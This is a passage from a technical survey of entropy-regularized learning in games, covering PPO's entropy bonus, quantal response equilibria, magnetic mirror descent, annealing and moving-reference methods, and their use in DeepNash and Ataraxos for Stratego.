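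Solvers can avoid listing the plans by using the sequence form, which stores the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves. The die game has 1,025 plans but only 22 such sequences. The corresponding bonus is dilated entropy. It adds up the entropy at every decision point, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. In the coin game, if the player continues with probability c and then mixes evenly, its dilated entropy is

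H(c) + 2c log 2,

where H(c) is the entropy of the first choice. This is largest at c = 0.8, where it equals log 5, the entropy of an even mix over five plans. The weights ignore the coin, so the decisions after heads and after tails both count in full. A maximum-entropy objective gives each of them half the weight, because the player faces only one of them in any play of the game. It therefore maximizes H(c) + c log 2, which is largest at c = 2/3.

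In a game with an opponent, the maximum-entropy objective has two versions, one that subtracts the opponent's entropy bonus from the player's payoff and one that does not. They are equivalent in a one-move zero-sum game but can differ in a longer game, because a player's move may determine whether the opponent gets to choose and earn a bonus. Suppose an opponent picks heads or tails in place of the coin, again with equal payoffs. A player that counts only its own entropy still continues 67 percent of the time. If it also subtracts the opponent's entropy, the two later bonuses cancel and it continues 50 percent of the time.

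The bound on exploitability from one-move games extends to the AQRE with an extra factor of T, the maximum number of moves a player can make. At each decision point, no action can earn more than α log n above the player's average payoff there, where n is the number of actions. A player can therefore gain at most Tα log n by changing its whole policy.

### The entropy term in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network policy. The network plays a batch of games, and for each move the algorithm estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more action a earns in situation s than the policy's average there. The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantages more likely, clipping the objective to keep each update small. An entropy term with coefficient c rewards the policy for choosing moves more randomly in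 the situations that occurred in the batch.

Close to the current policy and without sampling error, PPO increases

Σ d(s) [Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) + c H(π(·|s))],

where the outer sum runs over situations, the inner sum runs over actions, and d(s) is how often situation s occurred. The usual implementation computes the advantages from the game's rewards alone, without any entropy.

To find where this process can settle, suppose a table stores a separate policy for every situation, every situation occurs, and the advantages are exact. Each d(s) then multiplies only its own bracket, so at a fixed point the policy must maximize every bracket separately. By the best-response formula for an entropy bonus, π(a|s) is proportional to exp(A(s, a)/c). The advantage is the action's value minus the policy's average value in that situation. This average is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving a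 softmax of ordinary action values at temperature c. If every player learns this way, the fixed point is an AQRE with α = c. Clipping doesn't change this fixed point, because clipping has no effect when the new policy equals the old one.

In the coin game, PPO therefore learns to continue half the time. Continuing leads to another decision with its own entropy, but PPO treats the frequencies d(s) as fixed during an update, so the update doesn't credit the first decision with that entropy. If the rewards also included the entropy of later decisions, the advantages would include it too, and the player would continue 67 percent of the time.

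### Normalized advantages

Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ. Subtracting the same number from every advantage has no effect on the fixed point. Dividing by σ changes the softmax to exp(A(s, a)/(cσ)), so the effective temperature is

α = cσ.

In the two-by-two game from the earlier sections, the payoff of a single play has a standard deviation of 1.2 near the Nash equilibrium. If each player's advantage estimate is its payoff minus its expected payoff, a coefficient of 0.05 gives a temperature of 0.06. Multiplying all payoffs by 5 also multiplies σ and the temperature by 5, so the equilibrium policies stay the same. Normalization therefore removes the dependence on reward units that a fixed temperature has.

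Advantage normalization also makes the effective temperature change during training, even when the coefficient is fixed. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the standard deviation σ of the estimated advantages falls from 1 to 0.3 as the value network learns to predict who will win. With a coefficient of 0.05, the temperature falls from 0.05 to 0.015, which changes the equilibrium that the policies are approaching. Much of σ comes from luck and the opponents' random choices, so noise in the game partly determines how random the policies are. If the advantages were exact, both σ and the effective temperature would be close to zero near a mixed Nash equilibrium, because players there are almost indifferent between the actions they use.

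### Convergence proofs for Markov games

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players see the current state and act at the same time. Their actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* that learning with an entropy bonus converges in these games to a unique maximum-entropy equilibrium, which they call a QRE. In this equilibrium, each player's values include the player's own future entropy minus the opponent's.

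At each state, the players run the regularized version of optimistic multiplicative weights, using estimates of long-run value as the payoff table. These estimates keep changing because they depend on how both players will act later, so the algorithm moves each one only a fraction ηα of the way to its new target at every step, where η is the policy step size. The current policies then converge to the equilibrium at a linear rate.

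If the game lasts H steps, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the equilibrium is proportional to (H²/α) log(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With a small enough temperature α, about H³/ε updates give an ε-Nash equilibrium. In games without a fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of states and to 1/(1 − γ)⁴. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the largest allowed step size is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.0125 for a ten-step game with any number of states.

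The bonus also affects exploitability more in long games. When the players have M and N actions, the bound on exploitability in discounted games is α(log M + log N)/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the one-move bound when γ = 0.99.

The proofs assume that a table stores every value and that the players receive exact expected values instead of samples. The players must also tell each other the entropy of their current policies, because both entropies enter the value updates. Cen and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether the algorithm could avoid this exchange by omitting entropy from the values. Doing so would change the target from the maximum-entropy equilibrium to an AQRE.

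### Small games with hidden information

Players in a Markov game see the whole state, but poker players can't see each other's cards. Sokota and colleagues extended their theorem on magnetic mirror descent to games with hidden information by using the sequence form and dilated entropy. Expected payoff is still linear in each player's sequence probabilities, so the two players' payoff terms cancel as they do in a one-move game. The policies therefore converge linearly to the normal-form QRE, given a similar limit on the step size.

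The researchers tested this on four small games. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and Leduc poker uses six. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and bid on the combined result. In Abrupt Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. A player who chooses an occupied cell loses a turn. The test versions have between 54 and 9,300 positions in which a player must move.

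For Kuhn poker and the 2×2 version of Dark Hex, the researchers computed the exact QRE with the game-solving program Gambit, and the policies converged to it exponentially fast. Gambit had difficulty with the two larger games, so the researchers instead measured how much the players could still gain in regularized payoff. This gain also fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

They then ran the algorithm in a form closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses ordinary action values and updates the policy separately at each information state, meaning everything a player has seen and done so far. A fixed point of this version is an AQRE. With a step size of α/10 it converged in all four games, although no theorem guarantees this. The proof for the sequence form doesn't apply because an action's value depends on the player's own later choices and on what the opponent's earlier moves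 reveal about hidden cards or stones. Both change during learning, so the payoff terms no longer cancel.

### KLENT and the count-up game

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence argument for the AQRE in turn-based games without hidden information. The paper studies KLENT, an algorithm whose update is the same as magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference when the weight β on the penalty for changing the policy equals 1/η.

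Their proof works backward from the end of the game. It assumes that the game's length is bounded and that the value estimates converge at each stage. The values of a player's last move depend only on the rules. Once the estimates are accurate, each update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way to its softmax target. When the policy at the last move converges, the values one move earlier converge too, and so on back to the start. The proof also requires players to see the full state. With hidden cards, even the value of a last move depends on how the opponent played earlier, so the proof has no fixed values to start from.

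Ota and colleagues tested KLENT on a game small enough to solve exactly. Two players start from 0 and take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total, and whoever reaches 7 or more wins. The first player always wins with perfect play. Working backward from the end of the game gives both this result and the AQRE, which the table shows for α = 1, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. The table omits the totals 6, where both moves win, and 1 and 4, where both moves lose against perfect play.

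| Current total | Best move | Gain in value over the other move | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | add 2 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | add 1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 2 | add 2 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 0 | add 1 | 1.19 | 0.77 |

An early mistake lowers a player's chance of winning by less than a late one, because the opponent may make a mistake too. Players are therefore less likely to choose the best move the further they are from the end, and the first player wins only about 66 percent of the time.

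The definition of entropy also affects the move probabilities here. When the total is 5, adding 1 leaves the opponent free to choose between two winning moves. A maximum-entropy objective that subtracts the opponent's entropy bonus counts that freedom as a further loss, so the probability of adding 2 is 0.94 instead of 0.88.

After 2,000 games with α = 1, KLENT's policy and action values matched the equilibrium computed from ordinary values. After 100 games, KLENT had learned only the policy and values near the end of the game, as the backward argument predicts.

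Ota and colleagues also give a convergence condition for one-move zero-sum games, α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4, where ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which the payoff table can stretch a vector. In the two-by-two game at α = 1, this condition allows step sizes up to 2.8, compared with 0.25 under the theorem of Sokota and colleagues. However, it guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium, while Sokota and colleagues' theorem covers any starting policies that use every action.

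In larger tests, KLENT used neural networks to play five board games, with α = 0.03 and β = 0.1. It reached an average win rate of 50 percent against fixed opponents after 75 million simulated moves. The strongest competing method, a version of AlphaZero that searches ahead during training, needed 300 million. Removing the entropy bonus lowered KLENT's performance in all five games. Without it, the win rate in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, rose to 75 percent and then declined as the policy became almost deterministic.

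On a 9×9 Go board, KLENT won 89 percent of its games after 800 million simulated moves. A variant that added entropy to the returns won only 14 percent. This is weak evidence against maximum-entropy values, because the variant also lacked the penalty for changing the policy, and the researchers report that removing that penalty alone hurts performance in Go. The board-game results are also of little use for judging convergence to equilibrium, because they measure wins against particular opponents, and because these games have no hidden information, so a player can play perfectly without randomizing.

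### Deep reinforcement learning with hidden information

Sokota and colleagues built a deep version of magnetic mirror descent by modifying an existing PPO implementation. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains networks to approximate fictitious play. The test games were 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks. To estimate exploitability, they trained another agent for 10 million steps to beat each finished policy. This method can underestimate exploitability because the trained agent may not find the best way to exploit a policy.

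Magnetic mirror descent had the lowest estimated exploitability and won the direct matches. PPO's estimated exploitability didn't reliably fall with more training. However, the researchers tuned the temperature and step size of their own algorithm and left the other algorithms at their default settings. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO's default entropy coefficient in the library they used is zero. If the baseline used that default, the comparison mostly shows the effect of adding regularization, not that PPO is worse when it has a suitable entropy bonus.

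Rudolph and colleagues tested that possibility. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Dark Hex. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. Their exploitability is half the sum used in the earlier sections, so it equals the average winnings of a perfect opponent who plays each side half the time.

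They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent, which they implemented as PPO with an added KL term. The other four, NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, were designed for games with hidden information. PSRO repeatedly trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies. ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving such games that reduces regret separately at each information state. R-NaD uses regularization.

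Each algorithm ran on each game with 50 random combinations of settings and three random seeds, for 10 million steps per run. The five best combinations then ran again with ten new seeds, so that lucky first runs wouldn't decide the result, for a total of 7,000 runs. The three general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. Head-to-head matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

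The entropy coefficient had a large effect. The best average results came from coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Researchers who kept the defaults may therefore have concluded that PPO fails in these games when it only needed a larger coefficient.

These coefficients aren't temperatures in units of reward, because the PPO runs normalized advantages by their standard deviation, σ. Wins and losses in these games are worth 1 and −1, so σ should be at most about 1 if the value network is reasonably accurate. The effective temperatures were therefore probably below the coefficients, and they could change during training. A discount factor of 0.99 also slightly reduced the weight of distant outcomes.

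Rudolph and colleagues point out several limits of their comparison. Four of the five games are similar, and each older family of algorithms was represented by only one of its many variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. For most parameters, the random settings stayed within a factor of eight of their starting values. For the three general methods, the starting entropy coefficient came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent and, at 0.05, was already at the lower end of the best range.

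None of the deep methods came close to solving the harder games. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their magnetic mirror descent code, they estimated exploitabilities of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. A version of counterfactual regret minimization that stores the whole policy in a table reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games after 512 iterations.

### Networks, samples and shared parameters

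The argument that PPO settles at an AQRE assumes a separate policy for every information state, but a neural network uses the same parameters in all of them. Suppose a network can't tell two situations apart, and the first of two actions is better by 1 in the situation that makes up 90 percent of visits and worse by 1 in the other. The entropy-regularized update then settles where the log odds of the first action equal (0.9 − 0.1)/α = 0.8/α, whereas separate policies would give 1/α in the common situation and −1/α in the rare one. The fixed point therefore depends on how often each situation occurs, and these frequencies change whenever a player changes its policy. In the experiments of Rudolph and colleagues, the policy-gradient methods also used one network for both players, so an update for one player could change the other's policy.

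Sampling adds further errors. The best-response formula gives every action positive probability, but a finite batch may contain no examples of an unlikely action. The estimated value of that action then depends on how the network generalizes from other actions. The value network is also still being trained, which can bias the advantage estimates that determine the next policy.

So far, only experiments show that separate updates converge to an AQRE in games with hidden information, even in tabular settings with exact values. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) offers a weaker guarantee for a policy-gradient method. Best-iterate convergence means that some policy reached during training is close to the target, but the final one need not be. To use such a guarantee, a designer would have to identify the good policy, and in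 large games exploitability usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

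## Reaching Nash by shrinking the penalty or moving the reference

With a constant temperature α and a fixed reference policy, learners that converge reach a regularized equilibrium, and further training brings them no closer to Nash. In the running game at α = 1, they stop at (0.489, 0.391) instead of the Nash equilibrium (0.4, 0.4). Changing either the temperature or the reference can remove this gap. One method is to lower α toward zero, which also lowers the bound on what a player could gain by deviating. The other is to keep α constant and repeatedly reset the reference to the policies the players have reached. The penalty then eventually pulls players toward policies they already hold, so it no longer distorts their choices.

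### Lowering the temperature

Learning is slow if α is tiny from the start, because the number of steps that magnetic mirror descent needs grows as (L/α)², where L is the largest payoff. Annealing instead starts with a high temperature α and lowers it during training. Suppose the designer halves α each time the learners have cut their distance from the current equilibrium by some fixed factor. Each stage then takes about four times as many steps as the one before, so all the earlier stages together take only about a third as many steps as the last. They also let the last stage, which is the slowest, start close to its target.

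The temperature α can also fall too fast. In the continuous-time equations, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate proportional to α, so the total shrinkage depends on the integral of α over time. If α falls as 1/t², this integral is finite, and learners in the running example can circle the Nash equilibrium forever. Finite steps impose a stricter limit. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent allows a step size of at most α/L², so each step shrinks the bound by a fraction of only about α²/L². The bound shrinks to zero only if these fractions have an infinite sum, so α must fall no faster than about 1/√t.

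In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) prove that annealing reaches a Nash equilibrium with gradient descent-ascent, one of the simplest learning rules. One player adjusts its policy to raise a shared payoff, then the other adjusts its own to lower it. At a fixed temperature, the policies converge linearly to the regularized equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Another reason to start at a high temperature is that uniform policies are then guaranteed to be close enough.

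Zeng and colleagues analyze two schedules for lowering α. The first lowers α by a constant factor between stages and reaches an error of ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε³. The second lowers α at every update k, keeping it proportional to k^(−1/3). One player's step size shrinks as k^(−2/3) while the other's stays constant, so the second player can keep up with the first player's slower changes. The error of the current policies then falls as k^(−1/3), so a tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as many updates. By their estimate, an earlier analysis without regularization implied a rate no better than k^(−1/10.5), and only for the average policies. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 30 billion times as many updates.

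The proof assumes exact gradients and that the regularized equilibria at all temperatures give every action some fixed minimum probability, which rules out games whose Nash equilibrium leaves an action unused. The researchers consider this second assumption restrictive and probably unnecessary. They tested the continuous schedule on a game with two states and two actions per player. Over 50,000 updates, as α fell from 1 to 0.027, the policies oscillated for about 10,000 updates and then converged smoothly. Without the entropy bonus they never settled. The method also converged in a second game, whose deterministic equilibrium violates the assumption. Plain gradient descent-ascent converged there too, so this test supports dropping the assumption but does not show a benefit from annealing.

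### Which Nash equilibrium annealing selects

When a game has several Nash equilibria, annealing also helps determine which one the players reach. At infinite temperature, the only QRE is uniform play. As the temperature α falls, this QRE moves along a continuous path. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium.

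In the earlier coordination game, matching on the first action gives a payoff of 2 and matching on the second gives 1. The first action does better against a uniform opponent, so the path starts by moving toward it. Each player's probability of choosing it is 0.51 at α = 10, 0.60 at α = 2, 0.80 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 0.5. The QRE near the second action exists only at low temperatures and isn't connected to the path.

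The limiting logit equilibrium need not be the best one for the players. In the variant where the first action always yields 2 and the second yields 3 only if both players choose it, the path is the same and leads both players to the first action, so each receives 2 instead of 3. The path favors actions that do well against opponents who play at random.

Steadily lowering the temperature may not be enough to follow the path. In the coordination game where each player gets 1 for matching on either action, the path forks at α = 0.5, and the branches are symmetric, so there is no reason to prefer either one. Such forks are rare, but even in typical games the path can turn back toward higher temperatures, so a solver has to raise the temperature for a while to stay on it.

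Gemp, Savani and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, use the path to solve games whose payoff tables are too large to store. Their algorithm, ADIDAS, starts from uniform policies at α = 100 and repeats these steps:

1. Each player samples an action from its current policy. For every pair of players, the algorithm looks up the payoffs of all combinations of their actions while the other players keep their sampled actions.
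2. It uses these payoffs to estimate the deviation incentive, which is exploitability measured in regularized payoffs, and changes the policies slightly to reduce it.
3. If the estimated incentive is below a threshold, it halves α.

The high initial temperature also reduces sampling bias. Suppose an opponent mixes evenly between two actions. A player has a safe action that always earns 0 and two risky actions. One risky action earns 1 against the opponent's first action and −2 against the second, and the other earns the reverse. The safe action is the best response, since the risky ones earn −0.5 on average, but a player who best responds to a single sampled action never chooses it. With softmax responses to sampled actions at α = 1, the safe action gets an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.45 for the softmax response to the opponent's actual mix. The bias shrinks further at higher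 temperatures. ADIDAS also averages payoff estimates over recent rounds, but some bias remains, so the algorithm has no convergence guarantee.

In the largest test, each of seven players chose one of 21 snapshots from a training run to play Diplomacy on its behalf, and received that snapshot's win rate as its payoff. Even after using the game's symmetry, the payoff table had 888,030 entries, and estimating them all would have taken over 100 million games of Diplomacy. ADIDAS brought its estimate of the deviation incentive below 0.03 with less than 2.5 percent of those games. With no entropy bonus the policies moved erratically, and with α fixed at 1 they barely left uniform play. These runs used Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, so they followed a path similar but not identical to the logit path.

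### Moving the reference

The second method keeps α constant. The players find the regularized equilibrium for the current reference, make it the new reference, and repeat. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) call their version Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They base it on a convergence theorem that Perolat and other colleagues published in 2021.

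Let π_n be a player's policy after n rounds, which is also its reference for the next round. By the best-response formula under a KL penalty,

α log(π_{n+1}(a)/π_n(a)) = q_{n+1}(a) − c,

where q_{n+1}(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's new policy and c is the same for every action. If a round leaves the policies unchanged, the left side is zero, so all of a player's actions earn the same payoff. Neither player can then gain by deviating, and the policies are a Nash equilibrium of the original game. This step assumes that every action still has positive probability.

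To see why the policies approach such a point in a zero-sum game, let π\* be a Nash equilibrium. Multiply the equation by π\*(a) − π_{n+1}(a), then add over actions and over both players. The right side becomes the total that the players would gain if each switched alone from its current policy to its Nash policy. This total can't be negative. The row player's Nash policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, the column player's earns at least minus that value, and their current payoffs add up to zero. Writing the left side in terms of KL divergences, summed over the players, gives

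KL(π\*‖π_{n+1}) ≤ KL(π\*‖π_n) − KL(π_{n+1}‖π_n).

Every round therefore brings the policies closer to Nash by at least the distance they moved, measured in KL divergence. Since the distance to Nash can't fall below zero, the moves must eventually become small.

The running game at α = 1 shows how this works.

1. With uniform references, the equilibrium is (0.489, 0.391), as before.
2. These policies become the references. Their log odds are −0.045 and −0.443, so the new equilibrium must satisfy log(p/(1 − p)) = −0.045 + 5q − 2 and log(q/(1 − q)) = −0.443 + 2 − 5p. The solution is (0.432, 0.354).

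| Round | p | q | KL divergence from Nash | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0403 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.0160 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.0066 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.0027 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.0011 | 0.083 |

In the second round q moves away from 0.4, but the total KL divergence still falls. After ten rounds both probabilities are within 0.002 of 0.4.

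The starting reference can be far from the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, where both players choose heads with probability 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. They start both players at a 0.999 probability of heads, with α = 0.2. The first round brings these probabilities to 0.896 and 0.263, and solving the same equations for a second round gives about 0.47 and 0.39.

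A higher temperature makes each round easier to solve but keeps its solution closer to the old reference. Near the equilibrium of the running game, each round divides the KL divergence by about 2.4 at α = 1 and by about 37 at α = 0.2, so four rounds at α = 1 reduce it about as much as one round at α = 0.2. If each round runs until magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to have cut the distance to that round's equilibrium a hundredfold, the four rounds take 84 steps in total and the single round takes 463. Moving the reference therefore lets the designer keep the temperature high enough for fast learning.

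The reference must not move too often, though. If the designer replaces it after every update, magnetic mirror descent becomes multiplicative weights with a slightly smaller step size, and play in the running game spirals outward. Each round must be long enough for the players to approach its equilibrium. Kenshi Abe and colleagues studied one such method, adaptively perturbed mirror descent, which replaces the reference at fixed intervals without waiting for play to converge fully.

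### Comparison with counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is the usual baseline in games with hidden information. It keeps running totals of how much better each action would have done than the policy it used, and favors actions with high totals. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium, whereas annealing the penalty and moving the reference are meant to make the current policy approach one.

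Magnetic mirror descent must change its temperature or its reference during training for a fair comparison with CFR. In their paper on the algorithm, Sokota and colleagues report that it was competitive with CFR when using tabular policies, and they describe it as the first standard reinforcement learning algorithm to do so. This result is experimental and doesn't carry over to neural networks, since tabular CFR did far better than deep magnetic mirror descent in the larger games of the previous section.

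CFR's advantage depends on storing a table. According to Perolat and colleagues, compressed versions have handled games with up to 10¹⁴ information states. Deep versions of CFR avoid the table, but they must either store many past networks or train another network to approximate the average policy. A method whose current policy converges doesn't need the past networks or the extra one.

### DeepNash

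Stratego is far too large for a player's strategy to be stored in a table. Each player arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until that piece is in a battle. Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind trained their agent DeepNash for this game by running R-NaD with a deep neural network and no search.

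DeepNash includes the penalty in the reward for each move. The player who moves loses α log(π(a)/ρ(a)), and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. Action values therefore include future penalties, as in the maximum-entropy objective of the previous section. Training ran for 7.21 million learning steps, with the temperature α fixed at 0.2 on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The researchers replaced the reference every 10,000 steps for the first hundred rounds and less often after that. During the first half of each round, they blended the old penalty into the new one to avoid a sudden change in rewards.

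Softmax policies gave every legal move some probability, including blunders, so an opponent who made harmless waiting moves for long enough would eventually benefit from a blunder. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the agent with a rule that removed moves with probability below 0.03 and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32. They also filtered out some remaining mistakes during play.

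DeepNash won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, which placed it third in both the yearly and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe the agent as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the evidence for this is its record against these particular opponents. They could not measure its exploitability because finding a best response in Stratego takes too much computation.

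That record has limits. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later Stratego system, notes that most strong players had already left Gravon and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Those opponents had little reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

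### Ataraxos

The later system, Ataraxos, uses annealing instead of a moving reference. Its reference policy for moves stays fixed throughout training and selects a movable piece, then one of that piece's legal moves, each chosen uniformly at random. The KL coefficient at training iteration k is 0.05/k^0.3, so it fell to about 0.002 over the run's roughly 42,000 iterations. A separate network arranges the pieces and has an entropy bonus that starts at 0.1 and falls at the same rate. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos applies the penalty on moves separately at each decision and leaves it out of the action values, so at a fixed coefficient the target would resemble an AQRE.

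The learning rate for moves also fell, from 0.0001 to 0.000005. This matches the theory of magnetic mirror descent, in which a lower temperature requires smaller steps. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the regularization too slowly left the agent weak. Lowering it too quickly produced fast early gains, but the policy then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. In runs with three random seeds, performance changed substantially when either the regularization or the learning rate was not annealed, although the researchers didn't retune the other settings afterward.

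During play, Ataraxos improves its policy by search. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 short continuations to estimate the value of each legal move. It then makes one magnetic mirror descent update for the current decision, with a weight of 0.002 on the KL penalty toward the frozen reference and 0.02 on the penalty toward the trained policy. The weights add to 0.022, so an estimated advantage of 0.05 multiplies a move's odds by exp(0.05/0.022), or about 10. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty toward the trained policy, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

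Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, over three weeks in 2025. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. Its training cost less than $8,000 and used about 160 million games of self-play, while DeepNash's cost an estimated $3 million or more and used 5.5 billion games.

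These results don't show that annealing is better than moving the reference. Ataraxos also had search, a different network design and a much faster simulator. The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works. The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, in which R-NaD usually did worse than magnetic mirror descent, is more direct evidence, but it used games much smaller than Stratego.

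The low final coefficient doesn't guarantee low exploitability either. The general bound for an AQRE grows with the number of moves, and self-play games averaged about 1,280 moves, or 640 per player. With ten legal moves per turn, the bound is 640 × 0.002 × log 10, or about 2.9, more than the difference between a win and a loss. As with DeepNash, the evidence of strength comes from matches.

### A test for training recipes

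The equilibrium a training recipe targets depends on whether the coefficient is constant and whether the reference is frozen. If both stay fixed, the target is a regularized equilibrium, however long training lasts. The table applies this test to recipes for two-player zero-sum games.

| Recipe | Coefficient | Reference | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a standard entropy bonus | constant | frozen (uniform) | regularized equilibrium |
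| Gradient descent-ascent of Zeng and colleagues | falls toward zero | frozen (uniform) | Nash |
| DeepNash | constant at 0.2 | moves | Nash |
| Ataraxos for Stratego | falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 | frozen | Nash, if the schedule continued |
| Ataraxos for Barrage Stratego | falls from 0.04 to 0.006, then constant | frozen | regularized equilibrium |

In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, the coefficient for moves follows a similar schedule but stops falling at 0.006, after about 560 iterations. From then on, the move policy has a fixed coefficient and a frozen reference. The program still won all four of its 50-game series against top-ranked players.

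Normalized advantages make it harder to tell whether the penalty is shrinking, because the effective temperature can change while the coefficient stays constant. To tell whether the reference moves, the reader has to check whether it is a fixed policy or a copy of the learner that the training code updates, as in some methods for training language models on preferences. In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, these checks identify only the target, since learning may cycle or settle on a different equilibrium.

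## Search regularized toward human play

DeepNash and Ataraxos were designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, so the pull of the reference policy fades. Keeping that pull can help an agent that plays with people, provided that the reference describes how people play. The uniform reference behind the logit QRE describes human play only roughly, even though economists introduced the QRE as a model of human behavior.

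### Quantal response in a matching-pennies experiment

In matching pennies, the row player wants the two actions to match and the column player wants them to differ. Goeree and Holt (2001) report in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* how people played three versions of it, each only once. In the symmetric version, the row player earned 80 cents for a match and 40 for a mismatch, and the column player earned the reverse. The other two versions changed only the row player's payoff when both players chose their first action, raising it to 320 cents in one and lowering it to 44 in the other.

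In a Nash equilibrium, this change does not affect the row player's policy, because the row player has to keep the column player indifferent and the column player's payoffs are the same in all three versions. Only the column player's policy should change. The table gives the percentage of first-action choices, with the row player's figure first. The last column is calculated from the QRE equations.

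| Row's payoff if both choose the first action | Nash equilibrium | People | Logit QRE, α = 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50, 50 | 48, 48 | 50, 50 |
| 320 | 50, 12.5 | 96, 16 | 71, 15 |
| 44 | 50, 91 | 8, 80 | 35, 77 |

Column players stayed fairly close to the Nash prediction, but row players responded strongly to their own payoffs. The logit QRE predicts a shift in the right direction, but the shift is too small. In the 320-cent version, the row player's first action is better whenever the column player chooses its first action more than 12.5 percent of the time, and a softmax player chooses the better action more often. But at any temperature, the row player's predicted probability of choosing the first action is at most 85 percent in the 320-cent version and at least 34 percent in the 44-cent version.

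Mistaken beliefs could explain the rest. QRE assumes that players know each other's actual policies, but people who played the game only once had no chance to observe them. A row player who expects an even split values the two actions at 180 and 60 cents in the 320-cent version, and at 42 and 60 cents in the 44-cent version. A column player who foresees this reasoning will try to avoid the match, as most column players did.

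### Restrictions that make QRE testable

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can fit any data when the errors are unrestricted, so a good fit to laboratory data is then weak evidence for it. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an earlier version of this objection by restricting the response functions without modeling the errors behind them. In a regular QRE, every action has positive probability, choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and players choose better actions more often than worse ones.

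The last condition alone gives a prediction for the 320-cent version. Suppose the row player chose the first action at most half the time. The column player's first action would then be at least as good as its second, so the column player would choose it at least half the time. But this would make the row player's first action much better than its second, so the row player would choose it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. The row player's probability must therefore be above 50 percent, and the column player's must be between 12.5 and 50 percent.

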